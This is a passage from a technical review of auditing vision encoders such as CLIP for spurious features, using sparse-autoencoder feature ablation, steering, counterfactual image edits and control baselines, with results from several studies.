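The search therefore did poorly even though the classifier relied heavily on the cue and the researchers had advantages that an auditor would lack. They knew what they were looking for, and because automatic clustering almost never worked, they outlined the clusters by hand after trying many settings.

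Another dataset contained microscope images of healthy tissue and breast cancer from two hospitals. The intended spurious feature was the difference in color between the two hospitals' images. SpRAy instead grouped the images by a black bar that covered part of a few images from one hospital. In the data that Delzer and Bender sampled, the bar appeared only in images of healthy tissue. In a task about blond hair, SpRAy often grouped the images by background color, although the intended spurious feature was gender.

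Such a result is hard to score. SpRAy missed the intended cue, but the black bar was a genuine artifact that predicted the answer in the training data. Counting the bar as a false alarm would penalize SpRAy for finding something potentially useful, but it would be worse to count every unexpected group as a success, because the images in almost any cluster have something in common. Delzer and Bender could not settle the question because they had no labels for the bars or background colors.

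The researchers could test whether the classifier relies on the bars by labeling them, adding them to images of cancer, and checking whether its predictions move toward "healthy". Unexpected SAE features can be tested the same way and should be listed separately as unconfirmed until then.

### Controlled changes of background

A drop in accuracy after a change of background can also be hard to interpret. CounterAnimals, a benchmark for CLIP, divides animal photographs into an easy and a hard set according to CLIP's accuracy. The hard set is meant to show CLIP's dependence on typical backgrounds. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) looked directly for the cause of the errors.

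One method groups an image's patches by the similarity of their embeddings. It then blocks CLIP's attention to each group in turn and measures how much the similarity between image and text falls. This produces a heatmap of the most important regions. If the heatmap for a wrong prediction overlaps mainly with the background, the method attributes the error to the background.

CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy set and 46.6% of the hard set, but the background caused nearly the same share of errors in each, at 6.2% and 7.3%. In many more errors, CLIP confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. Correct answers can also depend on the background. In one example, CLIP recognized a water ouzel, a bird that lives by streams, from the surrounding water.

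Agarwal and colleagues built a benchmark called COVAR to separate the possible causes. They took 50 images from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 settings, such as a beach or a kitchen. They then changed the scale, viewpoint, orientation or position of the objects, for a total of 396,000 images. When only the background changed, ViT-B/16's accuracy fell by an average of 23.8 points. The drop was more than 50 points for some classes and almost zero for others.

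The following results are for OpenAI's ViT-B/16. The changes in viewpoint and scale are in addition to the new backgrounds.

| Change | Accuracy | Background-driven share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| New background | 52.2% | 15.6% |
| New viewpoint | 26.1% | 16.8% |
| New scale | 25.0% | 33.9% |

Changing the viewpoint lowered accuracy about as much as changing the scale did, but only the scale change made background-driven errors much more common. An auditor could not detect this difference from accuracy alone. Background-driven errors increased after the scale change in all 18 CLIP-type models in the benchmark, including the largest.

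The shares are estimates because they depend on the heatmap, and CLIP heatmaps may not highlight the parts of the image that the model used. The editing model may also have damaged some objects when it replaced their surroundings, which would lower accuracy for a reason unrelated to the background. COVAR doesn't test dictionaries, but its known backgrounds would make it easy to check whether a supposed beach feature responds to beaches behind many different objects.

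### A fair test of discovery

A fair test would plant cues in the encoder's own training data and hide the answer from the people searching. Training full-sized CLIP models for this would be expensive, but Stojnić and colleagues showed that smaller training runs can reveal the effect of a correlation. The test could work as follows:

1. Train or fine-tune several encoders on the same images, with a watermark that accompanies one subject rarely, often or almost always. Vary its size and opacity too. Train some encoders without any planted correlation.
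2. Use a linear probe and pairs of images with and without the watermark to check that each encoder has learned to represent it. Train a classifier on each encoder and measure how many predictions the watermark changes.
3. Give the encoders to a separate team without saying what the cue is or which encoders have it. Set the same time limit for each encoder and the same maximum number of features to report.
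4. Have the team submit a ranked list of suspicious features, with a description of each, before anyone reveals the answer.
5. Count the misses and false alarms at each strength. Test unexpected finds with their own image pairs and report them separately.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are ten encoders at each strength.

| Planted correlation | Encoders in which the team reports the watermark |
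|---|---|
| None | 1 of 10 |
| Weak | 2 of 10 |
| Medium | 6 of 10 |
| Strong | 9 of 10 |

The team would have missed one strong correlation, four medium ones and eight weak ones, and raised one false alarm. Its detection rate for weak correlations would be barely distinguishable from its false-alarm rate. If the watermark changed many predictions even in encoders with weak correlations, finding no spurious features in a real encoder with the same search would offer little reassurance.

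## Switching features off inside the encoder

Editing an image usually changes many dictionary features at once. Researchers can instead leave the image alone and change one feature's activation while the encoder runs. If the predicted class then changes, the original prediction probably depended on that feature, although damage to the encoder can also change a prediction.

Developers sometimes remove features to repair a classifier, but auditors do it mainly to test whether the classifier uses them. If removing a background feature raises worst-group accuracy, the background was probably causing errors.

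### The procedure

Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, describe the intervention in six steps:

1. Run the encoder up to the SAE's layer. Compute the feature activations for each token's vector x, and the reconstruction x̂.
2. Record the reconstruction error, e = x − x̂.
3. Change the activation of one feature.
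4. Rebuild the vector from the changed activations to get x̂′.
5. Add the error back, so that x′ = x̂′ + e.
6. Run the rest of the network on x′ and compare the output with the original.

Because of step 5, everything except the chosen feature cancels out. If the feature has direction v and its activation changes from z to z′, then

x′ = x + (z′ − z)v.

Without step 5, the output can change even if no feature is switched off. When Lim and colleagues replaced CLIP's layer 11 vectors with PatchSAE's reconstructions and left every feature on, zero-shot ImageNet accuracy fell from 68.25% to 64.82%. An auditor who leaves out step 5 should therefore compare each removal with this reconstruction-only run, to avoid attributing the 3.4-point loss to the removed feature.

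### Zero, average or amplified

Researchers usually set a feature's activation to zero, replace it with its average over a dataset, or amplify it. These changes can give different answers. Suppose a feature for water backgrounds adds 0.5 to a bird classifier's score per unit of activation, and a positive score means "waterbird". The feature's average activation is 1, and in two photographs of landbirds, everything else contributes −0.4 to the score. Setting the activation to zero gives both photographs a score of −0.4, while replacing it with the average gives them 0.1, so the classifier labels them "waterbird" only in the second case.

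| Feature's activation | Landbird on water (activation 3) | Landbird on land (activation 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.1, waterbird | −0.4, landbird |
| Zero | −0.4, landbird | −0.4, landbird |
| Average | 0.1, waterbird | 0.1, waterbird |
| Set to 6 | 2.6, waterbird | 2.6, waterbird |

Setting the feature's activation to zero shows that the water caused the error in the first photograph. Replacing the activation with its average leaves enough of the cue to keep that error, and adds enough to the second photograph to create a new one. Setting the activation to 6 shows that the feature can produce the answer "waterbird", but this happens even in the photograph where the feature had played no part.

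Replacing a feature's activation with its average makes more sense than setting it to zero when the feature is active on nearly every image, because zero would then be an unusual value. If a feature is rarely active, its average is close to zero, so the two methods give nearly the same result.

### Single predictions and whole classes

Stevens and colleagues used an SAE with 24,576 features on layer 11 of CLIP ViT-B/16. They selected the wing in a photograph of a blue jay and found a feature for blue feathers. When they suppressed this feature, the prediction changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue plumage. Random damage is an unlikely explanation, since it could have changed the prediction to almost any species.

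In a second example, they used DINOv2 and a classifier that labels each part of a scene. Suppressing a sand feature everywhere in the image changed the labels of sandy areas to "earth, ground" and "water" and left the other labels almost unchanged. But the researchers found these features by searching the dictionary by hand, and they don't report how often such edits fail. Blue feathers are also legitimate evidence for a blue jay, so the examples show how the method works but don't test it on a spurious feature.

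For each ImageNet class, Lim and colleagues found the features that were active most often in its training images and switched them off. Accuracy fell sharply as they switched off more of these features. Switching off the same number of random features, or of the features most active across the whole dataset, had little effect until the number was large.

The second comparison is more informative, because a random feature is usually inactive, and removing an inactive feature changes nothing. The dataset-wide features were active on many images, yet removing them hardly affected zero-shot classification. They may add similar amounts to the scores of all the classes, which would leave the ranking unchanged.

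A feature's effect can also change when a developer adapts CLIP. Lim and colleagues studied MaPLe, which adds a few trained tokens to both of CLIP's encoders. On a set of flower classes, MaPLe raised accuracy from 56.3% to 88.1%, although the most active features for each class stayed almost the same. In some cases, MaPLe classified images correctly from the same few features that led the original CLIP to misclassify them. An auditor would therefore have to repeat the removal tests on the adapted model.

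### Steerable features

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, measured how many features can change CLIP's output when amplified. They trained SAEs with 49,152 features on the layers of ViT-B/32. They set one feature at a time to a fixed value on every patch and recorded how CLIP's probabilities over a list of 5,000 words changed. A feature's steerability score is the sum of the squared changes. The score is close to 1 if the feature moves nearly all the probability to one word, and about 1/n if it spreads the probability evenly over n words.

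Joseph and colleagues call a feature steerable if its score is above 0.10, which is equivalent to spreading the probability evenly over fewer than ten words. In a sample of 12,000 features from layer 11, 1,322 (11%) were steerable, and about 100 of those moved essentially all the probability to a single word. Across the deeper layers, 10% to 15% of features were steerable. The share was similar for CLIP's own neurons, but the SAE has many more features than the layer has neurons. At layer 11, a sample of a quarter of the features could steer CLIP toward about 550 of the words, while a sample of a quarter of the neurons could steer it toward about 50.

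These shares don't estimate how many features CLIP uses. The researchers set the activations to 150 because larger values made no further difference. A feature that is steerable at that setting may have little effect at its normal strength. A feature can also fail the test even though predictions depend on it. For example, one coherent feature raised the probabilities of "sand", "desert", "beach" and "ground", among others, but no single word in the list matched it. Joseph and colleagues add that some features may only work together with others.

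### Hair color and backgrounds

Joseph and colleagues also removed features related to known spurious correlations. In their version of CelebA, the task is to predict gender and the spurious feature is blond hair, the reverse of the usual test. They chose the features as follows:

1. Divide the training images into those with the spurious feature and those without.
2. Select every SAE feature whose average activation is higher in the first group by more than a threshold.
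3. Zero the selected features and measure accuracy on validation images. Repeat with many thresholds.
4. Keep the threshold that works best, and measure accuracy on separate test images.

The strict rule selected the threshold that most improved both overall and worst-group accuracy. The relaxed rule prioritized the worst group and allowed accuracy on the other groups to fall by up to 4%. Both rules require labels for the spurious feature and the class, so the experiment tests whether CLIP uses a cue that someone has already named. It provides no evidence that an auditor would have discovered the cue.

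The table shows worst-group accuracy in the best layer, with layers numbered from zero. For the random features and neurons, it shows the best result in any layer.

| Test and rule | Best layer | Before | SAE features removed | Random SAE features removed | Neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, strict | 7 and 8 | 77.8% | 81.1% | 77.8% | 78.9% |
| CelebA, relaxed | 9 | 77.8% | 86.7% | 78.9% | 80.6% |
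| Waterbirds, strict | 2 | 22.4% | 24.6% | 22.4% | 22.4% |
| Waterbirds, relaxed | 5 | 22.4% | 36.6% | 22.6% | 22.4% |

The CelebA results suggest that hair color affects some of CLIP's gender predictions, but the strict gain is small. All the CelebA worst-group accuracies are multiples of 1/180, so the group probably has 180 photographs, which would mean that six more are classified correctly. The improvement appears in most layers, which makes it more convincing than a single result of this size.

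On Waterbirds, CLIP still misclassified nearly two thirds of the worst group in the best result. Gandelsman and colleagues had achieved a much larger improvement by removing attention heads for location, though in a larger CLIP model. In most layers, the strict rule left accuracy unchanged, presumably because no threshold improved the validation results. Those layers may still respond to backgrounds. Joseph and colleagues suggest that diffuse properties such as backgrounds are easier to separate in early layers, before the encoder mixes them with other information.

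The random control is weaker than it looks because only 300 to 700 of the 49,152 features, about 1%, are active on a typical patch. Most of the randomly chosen features were therefore already at zero, and the control mainly shows that removing inactive features does no harm.

### Removing active features at random

Chen, Li and Peng (2026) used a harder control in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*. They worked with cross-layer transcoders, which are sparse dictionaries that predict the outputs of the encoder's MLPs instead of rebuilding a layer's vector. They used a linear probe on CLIP ViT-B/32 to list the features that mattered in Waterbirds training images with water backgrounds and, separately, in those with land backgrounds. They kept the features on both lists, which should describe the birds, and replaced the rest with their averages. They did the same with SAEs of equal size and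 sparsity. For the control, they removed the same number of features, chosen at random from the highly active ones.

| Method | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98% | 48% |
| SAE | 99% | 53% |
| BatchTopK SAE | 97% | 56% |
| SpLiCE, land terms chosen by hand | 97% | 60% |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 95% | 71% |
| Random active features | 100% | 22% |

Removing random active features made the probe much more likely to predict "landbird". Random removal can therefore favor one class, and a different random set might have favored waterbirds and looked like a successful correction. The transcoder's gain of 23 points is large, but some of it could come from such a shift, since accuracy on landbirds also fell. Accuracy on landbirds on water would help settle this. It would fall if the probe had merely become more likely to predict "waterbird", and should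 rise if the probe had stopped relying on the background. Chen and colleagues report only the two groups in the table.

They also tested 50 ImageNet classes. Removing the ten features with the strongest estimated influence on each class lowered CLIP's accuracy from 60% to 22%. Removing random features instead raised it to 66%, so a change of a few points in this setup is not good evidence that a feature matters.

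Chen and colleagues also searched for spurious features without background labels. They looked for features that strongly influence a class but rarely appear with it. In a network trained on ImageNet, they found that graffiti influenced the freight car class and bird feeders influenced the hummingbird class. But their rule counts a strong feature as "causal" if it often appears with the class, so a beach that appears in most photographs of sea turtles could be counted as causal even though it is only background.

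This kind of test doesn't require a dictionary. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) removed background-related components directly from CLIP's weights, which improved overall and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

### Printed text

Joseph and colleagues got clearer results with printed text. They compared ImageNet photographs with copies that had misleading words on them, and selected last-layer features that were more active on the copies. They then added any feature whose direction had a cosine similarity above 0.2 with a selected one, to catch text features the first step had missed. The final set had 495 features, about 1% of the dictionary.

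Zeroing all of them improved accuracy on three collections of images with misleading text. The table compares this with Defense-Prefix, which trains an extra token that goes before the class name in the text prompt.

| Test images | No defense | SAE features removed | Defense-Prefix | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTA-100 | 66% | 72% | 73% | 73% |
| PAINT | 63% | 67% | 66% | 67% |
| Materzyńska and colleagues | 54% | 79% | 83% | 88% |

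Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell by only 0.7 points, so general damage is unlikely to explain the 25-point gain on the third collection. The result shows that CLIP uses information in the 495 features as a group, but not how many of them matter or whether switching off any one alone would change a prediction.

### Turning the edited vectors back into images

Even when removing a feature changes a prediction, it may be unclear which property the feature represents. To make this visible, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, edit features in DINOv3 and SigLIP 2 and reconstruct images from the edited patch tokens with a separate network. They multiply a feature's activation by a factor between 0 and 4, but only in the patches where it is most active.

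One feature's top images showed birds with pale tails, so it might have responded to the tail's color, its position or flight. Amplifying the feature turned the tail white, which suggests that it responds to color. The same approach could help an auditor tell whether a feature responds to watermarks or kitchens when its top images show both.

Gu and colleagues then fed the pictures back into the encoder to check whether the edited feature had changed in the intended direction. Patch features did so in 64.4% of cases, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Class-token features, which they edited indirectly through groups of patch features, did so in 87.0%. The image generator may have caused some of the failures. The study didn't test spurious features, and a visible change in the picture doesn't show that a classifier uses the property.

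### When removal damages the encoder

An intervention can give the later layers a vector unlike any they normally receive. Gu and colleagues saw this when they edited every component of the patch vectors along a gradient, without using the SAE. The reconstructed images degraded badly once the edit exceeded about 1% of the vectors' overall length. Edits built from SAE directions worked at much greater strengths.

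Removing a feature can also strengthen the remaining ones through normalization. Suppose a token's vector has a background part of length 4 and a perpendicular bird part of length 3, so its total length is 5. Normalization divides the vector by roughly its length, which shrinks the bird part to about 0.6. Without the background, the total length is 3 and the bird part becomes about 1. The later layers then get a stronger bird signal, so accuracy could improve even if the background had never misled the classifier.

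A good control would remove a random set of other active features from the same images and scale the change to the same length, which is 4 in the example. If that improves accuracy on waterbirds just as much, the gain has little to do with the background. Several random sets are better than one, because each may favor a different class.

Matching the length of two interventions doesn't guarantee that they are equally strong. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows this in language models. It compares two ways of calculating the activations of the same SAE features, using each to edit the model on 304 inputs. The first edit changed the model's answer on 175 of them. The second, scaled to the same total length, failed to change 11 of those answers but changed one other. When the second edit was instead scaled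 to change the model's overall output probabilities by the same amount as the first, the two agreed on every input. Matching the outputs is less suitable for testing whether a model uses a feature, because it fixes in advance part of what the test should measure. An auditor can instead try several lengths and check whether the suspected feature has a larger effect than the controls at each one.

### When the cue survives removal

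The opposite error is to conclude that a classifier ignores a cue because removing one feature did not change the prediction. Suppose that three features respond to watermarks and each adds 0.4 to the score for the wrong class, while everything else adds up to −0.3. The total is 0.9, and the classifier picks the wrong class whenever the total is positive. Removing any one of the features leaves 0.5, and removing two leaves 0.1. Only removing all three corrects the prediction, so an auditor who tested them one at a time would wrongly conclude that none of them contributes to the mistake.

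Such groups are common because SAEs split concepts. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, allows that several features in one SAE may together serve the same function as a single feature in another. Removing related features together, as Joseph and colleagues did for printed text, reduces the problem. But a larger group is also more likely to include legitimate evidence, so the random control should include more features too.

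The cue can also remain in parts of the activations that the switched-off features don't cover. Adding back the reconstruction error restores whatever the SAE failed to capture, which may include part of a watermark. Leaving the error out would remove that part too, but the auditor would then need to compare the result with a reconstruction-only run in which no features are switched off. In a late layer, the class token may already contain the cue, and removing it from the patch tokens would leave it there.

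To find out how much of the cue remains after the removal, the auditor can train a linear probe on the encoder's output. For example, after An and colleagues zeroed their gender features, a classifier could still predict gender. If the audited classifier's predictions stay the same after such a removal, it may still be using gender. If its predictions stay the same and the probe's accuracy falls to chance, the auditor has much better reason to think that the audited classifier doesn't need the cue.

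## Counterfactual images and how often a discovered feature changes a decision

An alternative to switching a feature off inside the encoder is to edit it, turn the edited embedding back into an image, and run the classifier on that image. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) used these counterfactual images to count how many decisions each dictionary feature changes. It is the most direct test so far of the difference between the features an encoder represents and those a classifier uses.

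### Ranking a dictionary by changed decisions

The method needs a trained classifier, an encoder with a dictionary, and an image generator that draws pictures from the encoder's embeddings. For CLIP, such generators go back to unCLIP, which *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022) introduced. For photographs, Bender and colleagues used the 6,144-feature Matryoshka dictionary that Zaigrajew and colleagues had trained on CLIP ViT-L/14. The ranking works as follows:

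1. Approximate the classifier with a sparse regression on the dictionary features. For image i, let yᵢ be the difference between the classifier's two class scores, and let aᵢ list how strongly each feature's direction is present in the embedding. The regression finds the weights β and constant b that minimize the average of (β · aᵢ + b − yᵢ)² plus λ(|β₁| + |β₂| + …). The penalty sets most weights to zero, and the features that remain are the candidates.
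2. Record the lowest and highest value of each candidate on a validation set.
3. For each image and candidate, move the feature to whichever end of its range brings the approximate score closer to the other class. If the approximate decision changes, count a flip in embedding space. If not, skip the image.
4. Render the edited embedding. The generator first works out the noise from which it would reproduce the original image, then draws from the same noise with the edited embedding. This tends to preserve the pose and layout.
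5. Run the real classifier on the rendered image and check whether its decision has changed.
6. Encode the rendered image and check that the feature moved in the intended direction. If it did, count a verified flip.

The method ranks the features with the most verified flips first. Step 3 depends on how much a feature's value can change. Suppose a photograph of a lifeboat has an approximate score of −1.2, a positive score means "fireboat", and each unit of a water-jet feature adds 0.4. The feature has to rise by more than 3 units to change the decision. If its value is 0 in this photograph and its highest value on the validation set is 4, raising it to 4 brings the score to 0.4, and the method renders the image. If the highest value is 2, the score reaches only −0.4, and the method skips the image.

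Rendering has an advantage over ablation when an encoder stores the same information in several places, because the classifier can respond to the cue in the picture through any of the copies. The classifier also doesn't have to use the encoder that the dictionary describes. The four classifiers in this ranking experiment were two ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch and two linear probes on DINOv3, so none of them used CLIP. A verified flip therefore shows that a classifier responds to the visible effect of editing a CLIP feature, but not how often classifiers built on CLIP embeddings rely on that feature.

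### The four classifiers

The simplest test used synthetic images, each containing about four three-digit numbers. The classifier had to detect the number 128, and Bender and colleagues planted a correlation with 713. The features for these two numbers ranked first and second in a dictionary of about 1,000, and no other feature had any verified flips. The conditions were unusually favorable because the researchers had trained the encoder to recognize exactly these numbers and set the SAE to use four features per image.

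The second classifier distinguished crocodiles from lizards, with the natural surroundings as the spurious cue. Changing a single feature often isn't enough to change a decision, so the researchers edited pairs, lowering one feature and raising another. Two of the five top pairs changed the animal, and these ranked above the other three, which changed the surroundings, for example by replacing rocks with grass behind the same lizard.

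For the third classifier, which distinguished freight cars from passenger cars, the researchers planted nothing. They used ImageNet's photographs as they were.

The fourth task was to distinguish fireboats from lifeboats. Fireboats often spray jets of water, and Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) had already found in *Spurious Features Everywhere* that ImageNet classifiers associate the jets with fireboats. A probe trained on all the photographs was at least 99.6% accurate, which left almost nothing to repair. Bender and colleagues therefore made the jets a stronger cue by keeping only the training images of fireboats in which the dictionary's water-jet feature was active and those of lifeboats in which it was inactive. The feature perfectly predicted the class in the 1,406 training images that remained. The 520 validation and test images still included fireboats without jets.

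### The water jet and "hertfordshire"

On the fireboat probe, the water-jet feature produced 444 decision flips in embedding space. The real classifier changed its decision on 109 of the rendered images, and in 92 of those the feature had also moved in the intended direction. Those 92 images correspond to about 21% of the original flips, and the water jet ranked first.

A feature labeled "hertfordshire" had 309 flips in embedding space, the second-highest number, but only 4 of them (about 1%) remained after rendering and verification. Judged by embedding flips alone, this feature would seem about two thirds as important as the water jet feature, but it had less than a twentieth as many verified flips.

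Many of the lost flips may have been errors in the sparse regression, which only approximates the classifier. On this probe, it had to predict DINOv3-based scores from CLIP features, which is difficult. The generator may also have failed to draw the intended change. The counts can't separate these explanations, so a 21% survival rate does not mean the classifier uses the water jet 21% of the time.

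The test was also easier than a real search because the researchers planted the cue with the same dictionary feature they later recovered. They describe the result as a check on the ranking, not a discovery. If the dictionary had split water jets across several features or merged them with boats, the cue might not have ranked first.

### Trains, tracks and graffiti

The freight-car probe is a better example of discovery. The most strongly activated feature in these photographs was "trains", which did not help explain the decision because both classes show parts of trains. Only four features in the dictionary had any verified flips, and "trains" was not one of them.

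The top feature changed the body of the railroad car in the edited images, which is legitimate evidence, although its label, "bin", sounds like an irrelevant object. The feature labeled "travelling" also changed the car body. Rail tracks came second, with 40 verified flips, and graffiti came third.

Neuhaus and colleagues had already found that graffiti affects this class, and their evidence doesn't depend on an image generator. They searched nine million photographs for ones that activated their graffiti direction but showed no freight car. Four ImageNet classifiers, none of them a DINOv3 probe, all predicted "freight car" for 179 of these photographs. The tracks feature was a new finding. Its label was roughly right but too broad, because the feature represented a central view down a receding track, not rails in any position. The edited images often contained no car, but the probe still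 classified these empty tracks as freight cars.

Here the edited images corrected labels that CLIP-Dissect had assigned from a word list, but such images are not always so informative. Gu and colleagues, who also render edited features, gave a multimodal model several kinds of evidence about a feature and asked which of two new photographs activated the feature more. Adding rendered edits of the feature's top images raised accuracy by 0.5 to 2.8 percentage points on birds and cars. On ImageNet, accuracy rose by 0.5 points for SigLIP 2 but fell by 3.3 points for DINOv3. Adding ordinary photographs with low activation raised accuracy in every case, by 1.7 to 6.9 points. An auditor should probably look at these photographs first, because they require no image generator.

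### Repairing the classifiers

Bender and colleagues then retrained the classifiers with the edited images, using the method from *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025). A teacher, either a person or an unbiased classifier, decides whether an edit changed the subject or only something spurious. If only something spurious changed, the image goes into the training set with its original class label. For example, a lifeboat with an added water jet keeps the label "lifeboat", even though the probe classified the edited image as a fireboat.

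The table shows accuracy averaged over the combinations of class and spurious cue.

| Task | Cue | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the number 128 | Number 713 | 74% | 87% |
| Crocodile or lizard | Surroundings | 57% | 64% |
| Freight or passenger car | Rail tracks | 96.4% | 97.2% |
| Fireboat or lifeboat | Water jet | 95.5% | 98.1% |

On the fireboat task, most of the improvement came from images without a water jet, where accuracy rose from 93.4% to 98.1%. On images with one, it rose from 98.8% to 99.3%. This is consistent with the repair having made the probe less dependent on the jet.

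The freight-car result is much less certain. Among the test images with tracks, the original probe misclassified one of 28 freight cars and one of 17 passenger cars. Correcting that one freight car would raise the average by 0.9 points, more than the whole improvement. The 40 verified flips show that a view of tracks can change the probe's decision, but the probe was almost always right on real photographs with tracks.

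Choosing which features to repair also involved judgment. On the two ImageNet tasks, the teacher was the study's first author, who decided which features were spurious after seeing the edited images. For the fireboat probe, the author marked "hertfordshire", the water jet and a feature for firework spray as spurious. These decisions would be more convincing if they came from independent judges who did not know how the researchers had planted the cue.

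### Removing a direction from the embedding

A simpler repair is to find the spurious feature's direction, remove it from every embedding, and retrain the probe. Bender and colleagues compared this method, called projection, with their edited images on two tasks where the cue matched the class in 98% of the training images. One was classifying a small square's brightness in Square, a synthetic dataset, with the background's brightness as the cue. The other was classifying blond hair in CelebA, with gender as the cue and CLIP as the encoder.

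The reported gain is the percentage by which a repair reduces the error rate. If accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, for instance, the error rate falls from 40% to 20%, so the gain is 50%.

| Task | Gain from projection | Gain from edited images |
|---|---|---|
| Square | 53.4% | 84.7% |
| CelebA | 22.6% | 70.6% |

The researchers attribute this to redundancy. The encoder spreads a concept over several directions, so the probe can still use the others after projection removes one. Editing the image changes the concept wherever the encoder represents it.

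However, the comparison is only indirect evidence of redundancy. An earlier version of the work, *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026), points out that projection can also discard useful information if the direction isn't fully separate from the subject. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) describes the same drawback in other methods that remove concepts from embeddings. The edited images also came with extra information, since an unbiased classifier acted as the teacher. The difference was smaller in the earlier version, where projection raised accuracy on CelebA from 55.0% to 66.8% and edited images raised it to 72.3%. Those gains are 26% and 38% of the possible improvement.

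### Three usage rates

"How often is a discovered feature used?" can mean at least three things, and the answers can differ by orders of magnitude.

One rate is the share of all dictionary features that change a classifier's decisions, which was 4 of 6,144 (0.07%) for the freight-car probe. It is low partly because most of the features are unrelated to trains. The rate would be different for another task, and lower in a larger dictionary with the same four useful features. It also isn't comparable with the 10% to 15% of CLIP features that Joseph and colleagues could steer by amplifying them.

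An auditor usually wants to know what share of a dictionary's suspicious-looking features a classifier uses. Measuring this requires listing the features that look spurious and then testing each one. Bender and colleagues instead tested features first and then judged which were spurious. Two of the four freight-car features with verified flips were spurious, so their 50% is the share of used features that are spurious. If the dictionary contained 100 suspicious features and the probe used only those two, the rate the auditor wants would be 2%.

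Neuhaus and colleagues come closer to measuring a rate across many candidates. They examined ten directions for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and judged 322 of the 10,000 (3.2%) to be spurious and harmful, meaning that the cue can make the classifier predict the class even when the object is absent. Randomly chosen directions would probably have given a lower figure, because the researchers selected the ten per class whose synthetic images the classifier assigned to that class with the most confidence. The directions also came from a classifier trained on ImageNet, not from a general-purpose encoder.

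The remaining rate is the share of images on which a given feature changes the decision. Bender and colleagues report numbers of flips, so the percentage depends on which set of images is used as the denominator. The water jet's 92 verified flips would be 18% of the 520 validation and test images, but 7% of the 1,406 training images. It would also help to report additions and removals separately, since a single count of flips combines two different tests. Adding a jet to a lifeboat tests whether the jet can make the probe wrongly predict "fireboat", and removing the jet from a fireboat tests whether a correct prediction depended on it.

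Even with a clear denominator, a verified flip is an imperfect sign of use.

### Uses that the flips miss

Some edits fail because the generator can't render them. Bender and colleagues found that far fewer flips survived rendering on ImageNet than on CelebA or Square. They suggest that ImageNet photographs are so varied that there may be no smooth path from one class to the other, but they have not tested this. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that unCLIP tended to produce noisy images when steered with ordinary SAE features.

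A generator can also fail to produce unusual combinations. In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026), an image model trained on CelebA tended to suppress the edit when prompted to add a beard to a woman, a rare combination in the data. This is a serious problem for an audit, because testing a spurious feature requires separating it from the subject it usually accompanies.

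Other edits visibly change the image but are too small to change the decision. Bender and colleagues' CelebA classifier relied on both hair color and gender. Their edits almost always visibly changed the intended attribute, but only 53% flipped the classifier's decision, because the other attribute still favored the original class. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026), a small study, suppressed eight SAE features one at a time. The effects were small and no prediction changed, which suggests that the evidence was spread over many features. Counting only flips would rate all eight features as unused. Also reporting the change in the classifier's score would show partial reliance.

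The sparse regression may also drop features before anyone tests them. If two features nearly always occur together, the penalty tends to keep one and set the other's weight to zero. The second then has no recorded effect on decisions, even if editing it would have changed many of them.

### Flips that overstate use

Rendered edits can change more than the intended property. The edits for rail tracks often recomposed the whole scene instead of adding rails to it. If the car disappears and the view changes too, a changed decision doesn't show that the tracks alone caused it. For the ImageNet images, the researchers also used a generator setting that amplifies the difference between the original and edited embeddings, and they moved each feature to the extreme of its range. Ordinary variation in the cue may have a much weaker effect.

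The verification step catches only some of these problems. It requires the feature to move in the intended direction, by any amount, so a feature that moved at random would pass half the time. The water jet feature passed in 84% of the rendered flips, well above chance. But the step doesn't check any other feature, so an edit can pass even if it also changes the boat, the weather and the camera angle.

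In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) measured how much such side effects matter. They trained an image generator with a separate control for each of seven properties that dermatologists look for in skin lesions. Turning a control from 0 to 1 should change only that property, so the change in a classifier's score should show how strongly the classifier responds to it. But the pigmentation control raised pigmentation by only 3.2 standard deviations and another property, blue-whitish veil, by 7.2, according to a separate model that scored the images.

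The researchers checked the audit on 16 classifiers, each trained to detect one known property, and the audit identified the right property every time. They also trained 18 classifiers on randomly shuffled diagnoses, so these could not have learned what melanoma looks like. In 13% of the tests on these classifiers, the audit still found a statistically significant increase in the score. Eleven of the 18 responded more to pigmentation than to any of the other three properties with reliable controls, although the response was usually weak.

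Side effects can also hide a classifier's response to a property. The control for blood vessels, for example, reduced other properties that the melanoma classifiers associated with cancer, which canceled part of the vessels' effect. A single experiment can therefore overstate how much a classifier relies on one property and understate how much it relies on another.

Rahman and colleagues handled the false positives by comparing each real classifier with the shuffled ones. After adjusting for differences in score scale, the real melanoma classifiers responded to the pigmentation control about four times as strongly as the shuffled ones. The same comparison would suit a ranking of dictionary features. An auditor could train several probes on shuffled class labels, count their verified flips for each feature, and treat only a clearly higher count on the real classifier as evidence that it uses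 the feature. Without such a baseline, it is hard to say whether the four flips for "hertfordshire" count as evidence.

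## Random dictionaries and repeated training runs

Classifiers trained on shuffled class labels give a baseline for counting flips. A dictionary needs a baseline too, because some of its features may reflect the SAE's training more than the encoder. One control is to compare it with a dictionary whose weights are partly or wholly random. Another is to retrain the SAE with a different random seed, which changes its starting weights, and check whether the same features appear.

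### Frozen dictionaries in language models

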